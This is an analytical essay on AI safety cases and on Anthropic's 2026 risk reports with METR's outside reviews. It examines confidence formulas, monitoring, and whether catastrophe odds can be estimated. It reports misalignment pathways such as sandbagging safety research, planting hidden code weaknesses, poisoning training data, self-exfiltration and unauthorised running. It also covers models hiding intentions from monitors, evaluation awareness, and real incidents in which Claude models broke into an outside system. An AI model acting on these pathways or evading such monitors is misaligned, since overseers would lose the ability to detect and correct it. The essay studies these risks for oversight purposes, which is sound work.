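Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the diverse case with a claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover instructions that should never run but could be dangerous if a fault activated them. Engineers can look for such code by running tests or by static analysis, which examines the program without running it. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in the claim on the basis of the tests and 90% confident on the basis of the analysis. The doubts are 5% and 10%. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is

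5% × 10% = 0.5%,

so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

The assessor must also consider the side-claim that the methods are different enough. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by confidence in the side-claim. If that confidence is 90%, the result drops to 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which can't be right if the only doubt is about independence. If the methods share all their blind spots, the analysis adds nothing, but the tests still justify 95%. Using 99.5% when the methods are independent and 95% when they aren't gives about 99% overall (90% × 99.5% + 10% × 95%). Multiplying by confidence in the side-claim makes sense only if the argument fails completely when the side-claim is false.

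Buhl and colleagues hope that several independent arguments for alignment could together make a decent case even if each is flawed. The diverse formula shows how much confidence combining arguments could add, and how much that gain depends on their independence. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, an assessor has 49% confidence in each of two subclaims. Multiplying the doubts leaves 74% confidence, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if the subclaims remove the same concerns, to 98%, if they remove entirely different ones. Arguments about AI could often fail for the same reason. For example, a model that recognises tests could undermine both a behavioural audit and a red-team exercise.

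The partitioned formula gives the right answer if the system will face exactly one of the listed circumstances and the weights are the probabilities of those circumstances, but a widely used AI system may face all of them. If ten hazards are certain to arise and an assessor is 95% confident that the system will handle each one, the average is 95%, but the chance that it handles all ten is only about 60% if the doubts are independent.

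The seven-day argument is cumulative, because the company can't respond to an attack it hasn't detected. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that each of the original estimates is already conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the product of 22% is exactly right for this argument. The new method therefore doesn't help Barrett and colleagues with their 99.3%, and would help only if the company had a second, independent way to stop an attack.

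Where subclaims depend on one another in more complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network. They give the example of a program that has passed its tests. Engineers use the same specification to write the program and to decide which test results count as correct, so one mistake in the specification can affect both. With invented inputs, which they say nobody should consider realistic, an incorrect program passes 33% of the time. If the engineers first make sure the specification is easy to test against, the rate falls to 13%.

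In the first version of the network, an assessor should be 99.5% confident in a program that passes. The same inputs imply 98.5% confidence before any testing, so most of the final figure comes from the assessor's starting assumptions. A developer who uses one AI model to grade another should likewise check for a shared source of error and a high starting assumption.

### Counterexamples to the calculations

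Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, examined 12 earlier techniques for calculating confidence in safety arguments. Where they could, they reproduced the inventors' example, then changed a few inputs to see if the answer still made sense. They found counterexamples for nine of the 12.

In one test, a safety argument covered 21 hazards, and the technique scored how well the evidence supported the claim that the developers had dealt with all of them. With good evidence throughout, the score was 0.80. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence for one hazard with overwhelmingly unfavourable evidence, the score fell only to 0.77, because the good evidence about the other hazards outweighed it. When they then described 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score dropped to 0.08. A developer could therefore turn a rejected argument into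 an acceptable one by dividing the hazards differently.

In another example, a system counted as safe if engineers had eliminated every hazard on a list. The original calculation assumed 85% confidence that the list was complete and gave 89% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list to 0.1%, confidence in safety was still 86%.

A third technique used a questionnaire to judge whether a record of hazards was trustworthy. One question was whether information existed about the competence of the staff, so two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence could earn a high score.

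Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that the techniques worked. Most papers offered only an example with a plausible answer. One reported an experiment with 31 master's students, and another a survey of 21 safety experts' opinions. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on these techniques to decide whether to put a critical system into service, and warned that people might trust precise-looking numbers more than they should.

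Bloomfield and Rushby accept many of the criticisms but reply that the calculations went wrong because assessors applied them to bad arguments. Under Assurance 2.0, assessors calculate confidence only after they have resolved the defeaters and checked that the argument is logically sound. They would reject a case with strong evidence against one hazard, or with a hazard list that nobody trusted, before calculating confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby's formula would also handle the hazard list better because it multiplies by confidence in the list. If that confidence were 85%, confidence in safety would be 76.5%, and if it were 0.1%, confidence in safety would be less than 0.1%.

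This reply is convincing for the extreme examples but less so for middling ones. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their formulas aren't very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many strong ones. If 19 subclaims have 95% confidence and one has 60%, the equally weighted average is 93%. An assessor has to notice the 60% and decide that it is too low for the subclaim to count as true, and the method sets no fixed threshold for that decision.

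The rule also means that many AI safety cases can't yet have a confidence figure. The debate case would fail the logical check because at least two of its claims have no evidence. That seems right, since any number for it would be a guess, but it limits the method to arguments that already pass the check.

Graydon and Holloway had suggested testing such techniques by checking, for example, whether different assessors get similar results from the same argument and whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby justify their formulas mathematically and report no such tests. They recommend the numbers mainly for comparing arguments, finding weak points and deciding where more work would help most. An assessor can do this without trusting the exact figures, by trying several assumptions about how the subclaims are related. In the example of the unreachable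 code, static analysis raises confidence from 95% to 99.5% if it is independent of testing and leaves it at 95% if it adds nothing new. The assessor doesn't know how large the gain is, but can see that the analysis is worth doing if it takes little effort.

### What AI safety cases leave out

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without much of the practice that makes it useful in other industries. Engineers in those industries start the case when they start designing a system and revise it until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly written cases about deployment, using tests of a finished model. Feakins and colleagues object that engineering decisions throughout development make an aircraft safe to fly, and that testing is only one of many steps. For an AI model, those decisions would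 include whether to leave information about weapons out of the training data.

In established practice, engineers first list the hazards. They eliminate those they can and make the rest less likely or less severe. They record the remaining risk, and a named person or organisation, the risk owner, decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. In Britain, the usual standard is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner can stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Without this process, a safety case can become a document that only confirms a decision the company has already made, which engineers call paper safety.

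Feakins and colleagues also find mistakes in how AI researchers build their arguments. One published template gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument for why that evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues developed their seven-day example from this template, and the weak step in their example suggests that the missing argument would have been hard to write.

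The debate case avoids some of this criticism because it covers how the company trains the agent and continues to correct it in use. But it is built around a training method and what that method could justify, whereas an engineer would begin with the hazards and ask which measures would reduce each one most.

Feakins and colleagues outline a safety case for two hazards, a model that pretends to be aligned and a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. For each, they list controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The outline shows how to organise such a case, but it draws its evidence from existing research and doesn't assess a real system. It also turns a test result into a claim about risk by describing work by OpenAI and Apollo Research as reducing the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A drop in how often a model schemes in tests is encouraging,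 but Anthropic's experience with training on traps shows that such a drop can greatly overstate the improvement outside those tests.

### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

Writing a safety case used to show that its authors understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that this can no longer be assumed. AI can now produce a coherent case that nobody at the company understands, and pressure to release models quickly leaves less time to examine it. They propose requiring the case to demonstrate understanding as well.

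Their method uses two documents. The first, the Understanding Basis, extends the safety case by explaining why the available knowledge is good enough for the decision. It lists the simplifications in the argument and gives reasons why each is close enough to the truth for this purpose. It also compares the case with outside sources and explains any disagreement. Reviewers look for signs that awkward facts were left out to make the case consistent.

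The person who has to approve or reject the system writes the second document, the Personal Understanding Statement. It covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be considering. For example, a manager might understand why one model is safer than another but never have asked whether the company needs either. For each subject, the decision-maker has to show that they can reason about it, explain it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it.

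Nobody can master every part of a large safety case, so the decision-maker may rely on specialists but has to say where and why. The statement also lists what the decision-maker doesn't understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item. Not knowing how a test works may be harmless if only its result matters, but not understanding an assumption the whole argument depends on is a reason to get help or postpone the decision.

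The proposed tests would make it hard for decision-makers to pretend they understand a safety case. In one, the decision-maker has to defend the case without help from AI. Another checks whether the decision-maker finds the logical flaw in a plausible AI-written argument.

The researchers tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people, and considered the risk that the agent might be scheming. Trying to justify their understanding led them to change the system and the safety argument as well as the documents, which they count as the main success of the trial. They also applied the method to the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the uncertainty and the stakes are much higher.

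That result is promising, but the people who designed the method also ran the trial. Nobody has yet taken the tests they wrote for the decision-maker, so it is unknown whether real executives could pass or whether those who passed would make better decisions. Understanding a weak case does not make it stronger, though a decision-maker who understands it is more likely to reject it.

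## Company risk reports and their outside reviews

In a risk report, a developer publishes its assessment of how much risk its systems pose, with its reasons. The developer can conclude that the risk is high, whereas a safety case has to conclude that a system is safe enough for its use. Anthropic has published several risk reports since October 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of them, so readers can compare Anthropic's reasons with an outside opinion of them.

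### From "very low" to "low"

In Anthropic's first report (2025), a pilot based on evidence available up to August of that year, Bowman and colleagues rated the risk of sabotage by the company's models as very low but not fully negligible. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and a broader Risk Report, and again rated the risk from misalignment as very low. In April, it gave Claude Mythos Preview the same rating but judged the risk to be higher than for earlier models.

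On 14 August, Anthropic published a 186-page report on its models as of 15 July. It raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

None of these ratings has a known numerical probability. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains "very low but not negligible" by quoting Anthropic's statement that the models pose no "significant risk" of actions that contribute "significantly" to a later catastrophe, but "significant" is also vague. The main claims of the August report use words such as "low", "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". The August report's definitions, which Mowshowitz goes through one by one in *Anthropic Risk Report*, distinguish kinds of misalignment and harm but don't give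 a probability for "low".

Readers can therefore tell that the risk went up but not by how much. Suppose one reader takes "very low" to mean one chance in 10,000 and "low" to mean one in 100, while another takes them to mean one in 200 and one in 100. Both now put the risk at one in 100, but the first thinks it rose a hundredfold and the second thinks it doubled.

Anthropic could publish a range such as "between 0.1% and 2%", which would show its uncertainty and still let readers see how far a rating has moved. It could fairly object that it has no basis for a precise figure such as "0.4%", and that printing one would suggest a measurement nobody has made. Numbers would also help with the August argument, which involves multiplying and adding quantities that Anthropic states only in words.

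### The breakdown of expected harm

Anthropic's August argument covers Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which is slightly more capable overall. It assesses the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations, minus whatever Anthropic's safeguards prevent. A computation counts as misaligned if it could affect the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. This definition excludes honest mistakes and careless code.

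The total has three parts. One is harm from misalignment that arises by accident in training and acts through any of eight listed pathways. In these pathways, a model might:

- hold back effort on safety research;
- deliberately undermine particular safety research;
- plant hidden weaknesses in code that would help later models;
- corrupt the data used to train later models;
- copy itself out of the company and operate on its own;
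- keep running inside the company without authorisation;
- undermine research at other AI developers;
- undermine decisions in major governments.

The second part is accidental misalignment that acts through some other pathway, and the third is misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose.

Anthropic then divides the harm from the eight pathways by type of misalignment. Known misalignment is any kind the company has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it would show up across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent if it needs conditions so narrow that tests could plausibly miss it. For each type,

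risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it exists × share of the harm not prevented.

The table shows what Anthropic claims about each factor.

| Type of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
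| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with the harm (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are a sufficient list, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, isn't a factor in the calculation but supports several of the other claims.

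Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, calls the splitting and factoring "accounting identities". They are true by definition, so all the evidence has to come from the claims. The breakdown is still useful because it shows where an objection would matter. For example, doubts about whether known misalignment exists would not weaken Anthropic's case, because Anthropic already assumes that it does. Its case about known misalignment depends on the harm being small and on safeguards preventing most of it.

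Some of the claims are inconsistent. A sum of risks can't be smaller than any of its parts, so if engineered misalignment alone poses a "low" risk, the total can't be "very low". Mowshowitz noticed this and also doubts Claim 7, because a developer that lists eight dangers and prepares for each has shown little about how it would handle a ninth. He would find the list a more convincing test if Anthropic had not designed its defences with those eight dangers in mind.

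Anthropic reasons that the claims together make the risk from the eight pathways very low, but it settled on the higher rating of "low" because its uncertainty had grown. Mowshowitz agrees with that decision, and it seems right, because an assessor who doubts an argument should not report the argument's result as the level of risk. But the published rating then depends on a judgement about how much to add for doubt, and the breakdown doesn't provide that judgement.

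### How much rests on Claim 1

A model has strong covert capabilities if it can deliberately defeat the methods Anthropic uses to watch and test it. Anthropic's evidence that its models lack these capabilities comes from evaluations in which the models were poor at complicated reasoning without writing it down, keeping their intentions out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving selectively.

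Claim 1 matters because most of the other claims have the form "we looked and found nothing". Finding nothing is good evidence only if a misaligned model couldn't have avoided detection. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

This example uses invented numbers to show how large the effect can be. Suppose an assessor initially sees a 10% chance that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment, and tests then find no sign of it. If the model lacks covert capabilities, tests would miss the misalignment 5% of the time and safeguards would fail to prevent 10% of the harm. If it has them, both figures are 80%. The table compares an assessor who is certain of Claim 1 with one who sees a 20% chance that it is wrong.

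| | Certain of Claim 1 | 20% doubt about Claim 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of misalignment after clean tests | 0.55% | 2.2% |
| Share of the harm not prevented, if the misalignment exists | 10% | 66% |
| The two multiplied | 0.055% | 1.4% |

The doubt makes the risk about 26 times as high, partly because clean tests are less reassuring and partly because a misaligned model that has passed the tests is probably good at hiding. The second effect raises the expected chance that the safeguards fail from 24%, the average before any testing, to 66%. An assessor who multiplied 2.2% by 24% would get about 0.5% and understate the risk almost threefold.

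Mowshowitz makes the same objection to Claim 6 without the arithmetic. If a model has pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected, the company is unlikely to have prevented the harm. Anthropic calls prevention only "somewhat likely" in this case, but even that seems optimistic.

Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, rests on four subclaims, each weaker than the claim. Anthropic says that experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely, that experiments in deliberately training misaligned models make it somewhat unlikely, that the particular training process was somewhat unlikely to produce it, and that the alignment assessment makes it unlikely. The four can together support "very unlikely" if they are largely independent. But the first and last both assume that Anthropic would have noticed the problem, so a failure of Claim 1 would weaken both.

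Evaluation awareness also weakens the alignment assessment, and it has become more common. In 43% of audit transcripts for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three slightly earlier models were 32% to 36%, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. As cheema complains, Anthropic said little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct the audit results for it.

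For known and context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic also argues that a model would need many attempts to do serious harm, and that monitoring would probably catch at least one. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of being detected, the chance of catching at least one in ten would be 97%. That chance would stay at 30% if every attempt exploited the same blind spot, or if one success were enough. A model that copied itself out of the company might need to succeed only once. Anthropic treats such irreversible threats under a separate subclaim, which Mowshowitz found unconvincing.

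Claim 1 is probably true of the models Anthropic assessed. Mowshowitz, who is sceptical of much of the evidence, thinks so too, but expects it to become less true over time. Testing for an ability to deceive testers risks being circular, because a model with that ability could hide it. Results from earlier, weaker models help, because those models would have had to hide their skill while they were still bad at hiding. These results help less if the ability appears suddenly in a larger model, a possibility Anthropic lists among its report's limitations.

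### What METR could see and what it concluded

METR's access has varied a great deal. For the February 2026 report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR reviewed the version of 11 February and a revised version of 3 March, and published both reviews. It did the same in May for the February Risk Report's section on automated research and development (R&D), and advised readers to start with the review of the original text (METR, 2026). Publishing both reviews is good practice because otherwise a company could fix the errors a reviewer found and leave readers thinking there had never been any.

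Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had access only to the internal version of the report, and they call their October review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check. METR had much more access for its November review of the August section on automated R&D, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data.

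The table gives METR's verdicts. The October verdict is as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarised it.

| Review | Subject | Rating METR accepted | Its criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low | Several subclaims were weak |
| May 2026 | Automated R&D (February report) | Very low | The evidence was inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment (August report) | Low | The methodology was questionable |
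| November 2026 | Automated R&D (August report) | Low | The models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

METR accepted the risk rating in every review, though it also found fault each time. The ratings may have been right. But a rating without a number is also easy to accept, because a company that thinks the risk is 1% and a reviewer who thinks it is 0.1% can both call it "low". Their agreement would be more informative if the company and the reviewer had each written down a probability range first.

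The November verdict matters more in practice than "low" suggests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, which Anthropic had reworded since its previous report. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company's best task-based tests had saturated by then. Once models pass nearly everything in a test, it can no longer show that they fall short of a threshold.

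Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning on this point. In the study behind the review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain how to put it together.

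With more access, METR therefore had better grounds for its opinion, but the public saw less of the argument. Readers of the October review can compare it with Anthropic's published claims, although neither they nor the reviewers could check the facts behind those claims. Readers of the November review have to trust METR's judgement of facts it isn't allowed to publish. It would help if several independent reviewers examined the same private evidence, because readers could at least see whether the reviewers agreed.

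An outside organisation can also write its own risk assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, assessed the risk that AI agents inside those companies would start running without authorisation. The companies still have to agree to take part, but the outside organisation chooses the questions, whereas someone who reviews a company's report tends to follow its outline.

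### A sound conclusion with a weak argument

METR's May review showed a clear gap between Anthropic's conclusion and the argument for it. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff about what the model could do.

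METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It had few participants, its answer options were too coarse, and its framing could have affected the answers. METR had also found in earlier research that it was hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also considered only the full automation of research, although AI could contribute to the danger well before that by greatly speeding up AI research.

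Even a perfect count would not have helped much. If 16 people drawn at random all say no, the true share of staff who would say yes could be as high as 17%. A larger survey would narrow that range but wouldn't show whether staff are good judges of the question. Suppose the survey would be reassuring 95% of the time if the model can't automate research, and 70% of the time if it can. An assessor who initially saw a 10% chance that it can would still see a 7.6% chance after a reassuring survey.

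METR said that on Anthropic's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of what it had learned since the model's release. Its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them.

The conclusion survived because months of public use had passed with no such report. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released the model. A company that relies on this kind of evidence has to release a model to learn whether releasing it was safe. The evidence is a reasonable basis for judging the next model if it is similar, but not if it is much more capable.

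The public can't report what Model 2 has or hasn't automated, because the model is only used inside the company. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. METR's access to internal evidence in November was therefore more useful than a second careful reading of the published argument would have been.

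A weak argument is a problem even when its conclusion is true, because the same method could miss a danger later. If Anthropic's survey would have been reassuring whether or not the model was dangerous, a similar survey would probably be reassuring about a later model that was dangerous. METR's criticism in May should therefore lower readers' confidence in future ratings that rest on the same method, even if it doesn't change their view of Opus 4.6.

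### Incidents as tests of the ratings

In 2026, Anthropic and others found several problems that earlier ratings had not taken into account. These problems test the reasons behind the "very low" rating, especially the assumption that the company would notice if something went wrong. They don't show that the rating was wrong, because none of them was a catastrophe.

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system outside Anthropic, one of four such incidents involving Claude models. Anthropic didn't find the break-in until August. Neither Anthropic nor METR knew about it when Anthropic rated the model's risk as very low in February and METR accepted that rating in March.

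Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the incident was discovered while staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR. An outside review can evidently uncover a problem before the reviewers read anything, because the company has to organize its records for them.

Mowshowitz sees the long delay as a reason to doubt the August argument. Anthropic had told readers it would notice serious misbehaviour by its models, yet it missed real break-ins until a scandal at OpenAI led it to search its old records. The comparison isn't exact, because the break-ins happened in tests with an outside partner, while Anthropic's argument is mainly about monitoring everyday internal use. The models also made little effort to hide. The incidents are therefore weak evidence against Claim 1, but fairly strong evidence against assuming that unhidden misbehaviour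 will be noticed quickly.

The incidents also bear on Claim 2, that known misalignment does little expected harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier system cards, so it knew about the misalignment but underestimated what it could lead to when someone connected a test to the internet by mistake.

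Anthropic raised its rating to "low" before it had finished studying the evidence. UK AISI published its incident report on Claude Mythos 5 on 4 August, ten days before the Risk Report came out, but Anthropic did not publish *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) until 23 October. Raising the rating first was cautious, but it means that "low" was provisional.

The August report also revealed a gap in Anthropic's filters, which are meant to block requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025. For the next eleven months, the filters did not run on its contractors' 133 million conversations with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic retroactively raised its February risk rating for chemical and biological weapons of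 known kinds, though no higher than "low".

The February rating was based on safeguards that were not fully in place. When a filter is good, even a small gap in its coverage can matter a lot. If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, 1% get through. If it is switched off for 2% of them, about 3% get through, so the risk triples. Contractors are fewer and easier to trace than the public, and probably make fewer dangerous requests, so the real effect may have been slight. Still, the estimate of how well the filter worked did not apply to requests it never checked.

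Both problems were mundane. A test environment had an internet connection it shouldn't have had, and a filter was off. Nobody could have found either by examining the logic of a risk report. A reviewer needs to inspect the company's systems and records to find such errors. Even METR's generous access for the March review was mostly to documents and answers to its questions.

### Should rules require risk reports or safety cases?

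Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that companies should have to publish risk reports rather than safety cases. A company racing against competitors may be unable to make an honest case that its most capable systems are safe, and may build them anyway. If the rules require a safety case, its staff have to argue for a conclusion they may not believe, and they have a reason to leave out whatever weakens it. A risk report lets them say that the risk is high and what worries them most, so the public and the government at least learn how bad the situation is.

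Anthropic's August report gives this argument some support. The company disclosed the filter gap and several training and security mistakes that it could have kept private. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. A company that had to prove its models safe would have found it harder to report such problems.

But a risk report can become advocacy too. Seven of the eight August claims are that something is low, unlikely or likely to be prevented, and the eighth is that the list of dangers is sufficient. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions. In practice the report was close to a safety case, except that its argument wasn't required to succeed.

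That difference is also the main argument for safety cases. They put the burden of proof on the developer, which has to change the system or not use it if it can't make a convincing case. If the developer only has to report the risk, it can call the risk high and continue. Anthropic's current safety policy shows why this matters. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says the company abandoned a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility.

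OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 call safety cases an aspiration. This lets the company practise writing them before it knows how to write good ones. That is sensible, because many claims in the published sketches have no evidence yet, but it also gives outsiders no basis for objecting when a system has no adequate case. Which models a document covers matters as much as what the document is called. OpenAI's May governance framework applies to models the company has deployed externally but only in some cases to internal ones, while Anthropic's August report assessed Model 2, which Anthropic didn't plan to release.

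Greenblatt's proposal seems the better minimum requirement for now, because a company can comply with it honestly whatever the level of risk, while a forced safety case would be worth little if its authors didn't believe it. The proposal would work best if reviewers could inspect the company's records and the company couldn't veto their reports. It doesn't settle who decides what to do when the reported risk is high, and if the company has promised nothing in advance, it will usually make that decision itself.

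## Whether the odds for a new kind of system can be measured

Anthropic's "low", Carlsmith's 5% and the superforecasters' 0.38% all depend on someone being able to estimate how likely a new kind of system is to cause a catastrophe. Some critics say nobody can, because nothing similar has happened before. If they are right, these estimates have no sound basis, and a claim to have lowered the risk may have none either.

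### Risk, uncertainty and reference classes

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). A risk is a chance that people can measure, either from symmetry, as with dice, or by counting similar cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Uncertainty is a chance they can't measure in either way. A business owner thinking of launching an unfamiliar product faces uncertainty because the situation is too unusual to group with others. The owner will still form an estimate, but Knight thought it was a mistake to treat that estimate like the insurer's.

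Even an insurer has to decide which cases are similar, a difficulty known as the reference-class problem. A 70-year-old marathon runner belongs to two groups, 70-year-olds and marathon runners. Their death rates differ, and the statistics don't show which rate to use.

For AI, the estimated odds can depend on which group of past cases is used for comparison. According to Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), forecasters worried about AI gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving others extinct, while sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Counting the harm AI has done so far wouldn't settle the odds. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend in deaths from AI would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe present technology, not the future systems people worry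 about.

### The case against extinction odds

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned these doubts into an argument about policy in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They say a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways: induction from past events, deduction from a theory, or subjective judgement. These three are close to Knight's list, and they argue that none of them works for forecasting human extinction caused by AI.

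Estimating odds by induction requires a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. For car accidents, switching to another reasonable set of past data might change an insurer's estimate by 20%, which the insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

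Scientists can deduce the odds of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to larger ones, and can estimate what size would cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory exists for how technology and governance will develop. Some researchers use guesses about the human brain to estimate how much computing power AI will need, but that wouldn't show whether people could control the resulting AI.

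The remaining way to estimate the odds is to rely on people's judgement. In the extinction tournament of 2022, a quarter of the AI experts gave estimates of 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates very close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a forecaster's good record on other questions isn't enough to earn trust on this one, since someone who is excellent at predicting elections would not persuade us that aliens will land next year.

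They also doubt that a track record could show who is good at judging rare disasters. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except that it reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. If they forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster got the better score under a standard scoring rule.

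That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with less than a 1% chance, about a thousand questions would be enough. But nobody could assemble a thousand past events that resemble an AI catastrophe, so the argument holds for extinction even if it overstates the difficulty for rare events in general.

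Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such forecasts. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could accept, and a number nobody can explain isn't one. They accept that better evidence could answer their objection. They also support forecasting nearer, more clearly defined events, such as scores on particular tests.

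They are right that a government needs reasons it can explain. But they also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is a claim about the odds. A reader commented that if forecasts are too unreliable to support restrictions, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions would backfire. The reader agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but thought policies should also help if the risk is high.

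### Acting without a measured probability

A decision-maker can't always wait for better numbers, and doing nothing, when it is an option, also needs a justification. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI to the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement.

Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion a year and might prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. A government that weighs expected costs should adopt the rule if it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by more than one in a thousand. If the government rejects the rule because of its cost, it is acting as if the reduction were smaller than that, whether or not anyone has estimated it.

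The calculation shows how accurate an estimate the decision needs, although the number it implies isn't evidence about the real reduction. If every credible estimate of the reduction is above one in a thousand, the government can adopt the rule without settling which estimate is right.

Some people think good decisions don't need probabilities. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, vmasrani recommends proposing several actions, criticising each one and choosing whichever best survives. Reviewers of a safety case do something similar when they look for defeaters. This method works well when criticism eliminates all but one option. If two survive, the advice is to keep criticising until only one does, but an official with a deadline may have to judge which remaining danger is more likely.

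### Calibration without frequencies

Scott Alexander defends giving probabilities to one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten), and Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept his case in principle. His main evidence is that some people estimate these probabilities well. Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, might put the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%. About 17% of the events to which the team gives that probability happen, even though there is no long series of identical presidents to count. An oil trader who used the team's figures would do better over time than one who guessed.

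Alexander also distinguishes a probability from the knowledge behind it. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a biased coin for someone who has no idea which side it favours. That person knows much less about the biased coin, but 50% describes the balance between the outcomes in both cases. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports a forecast can ask about that separately.

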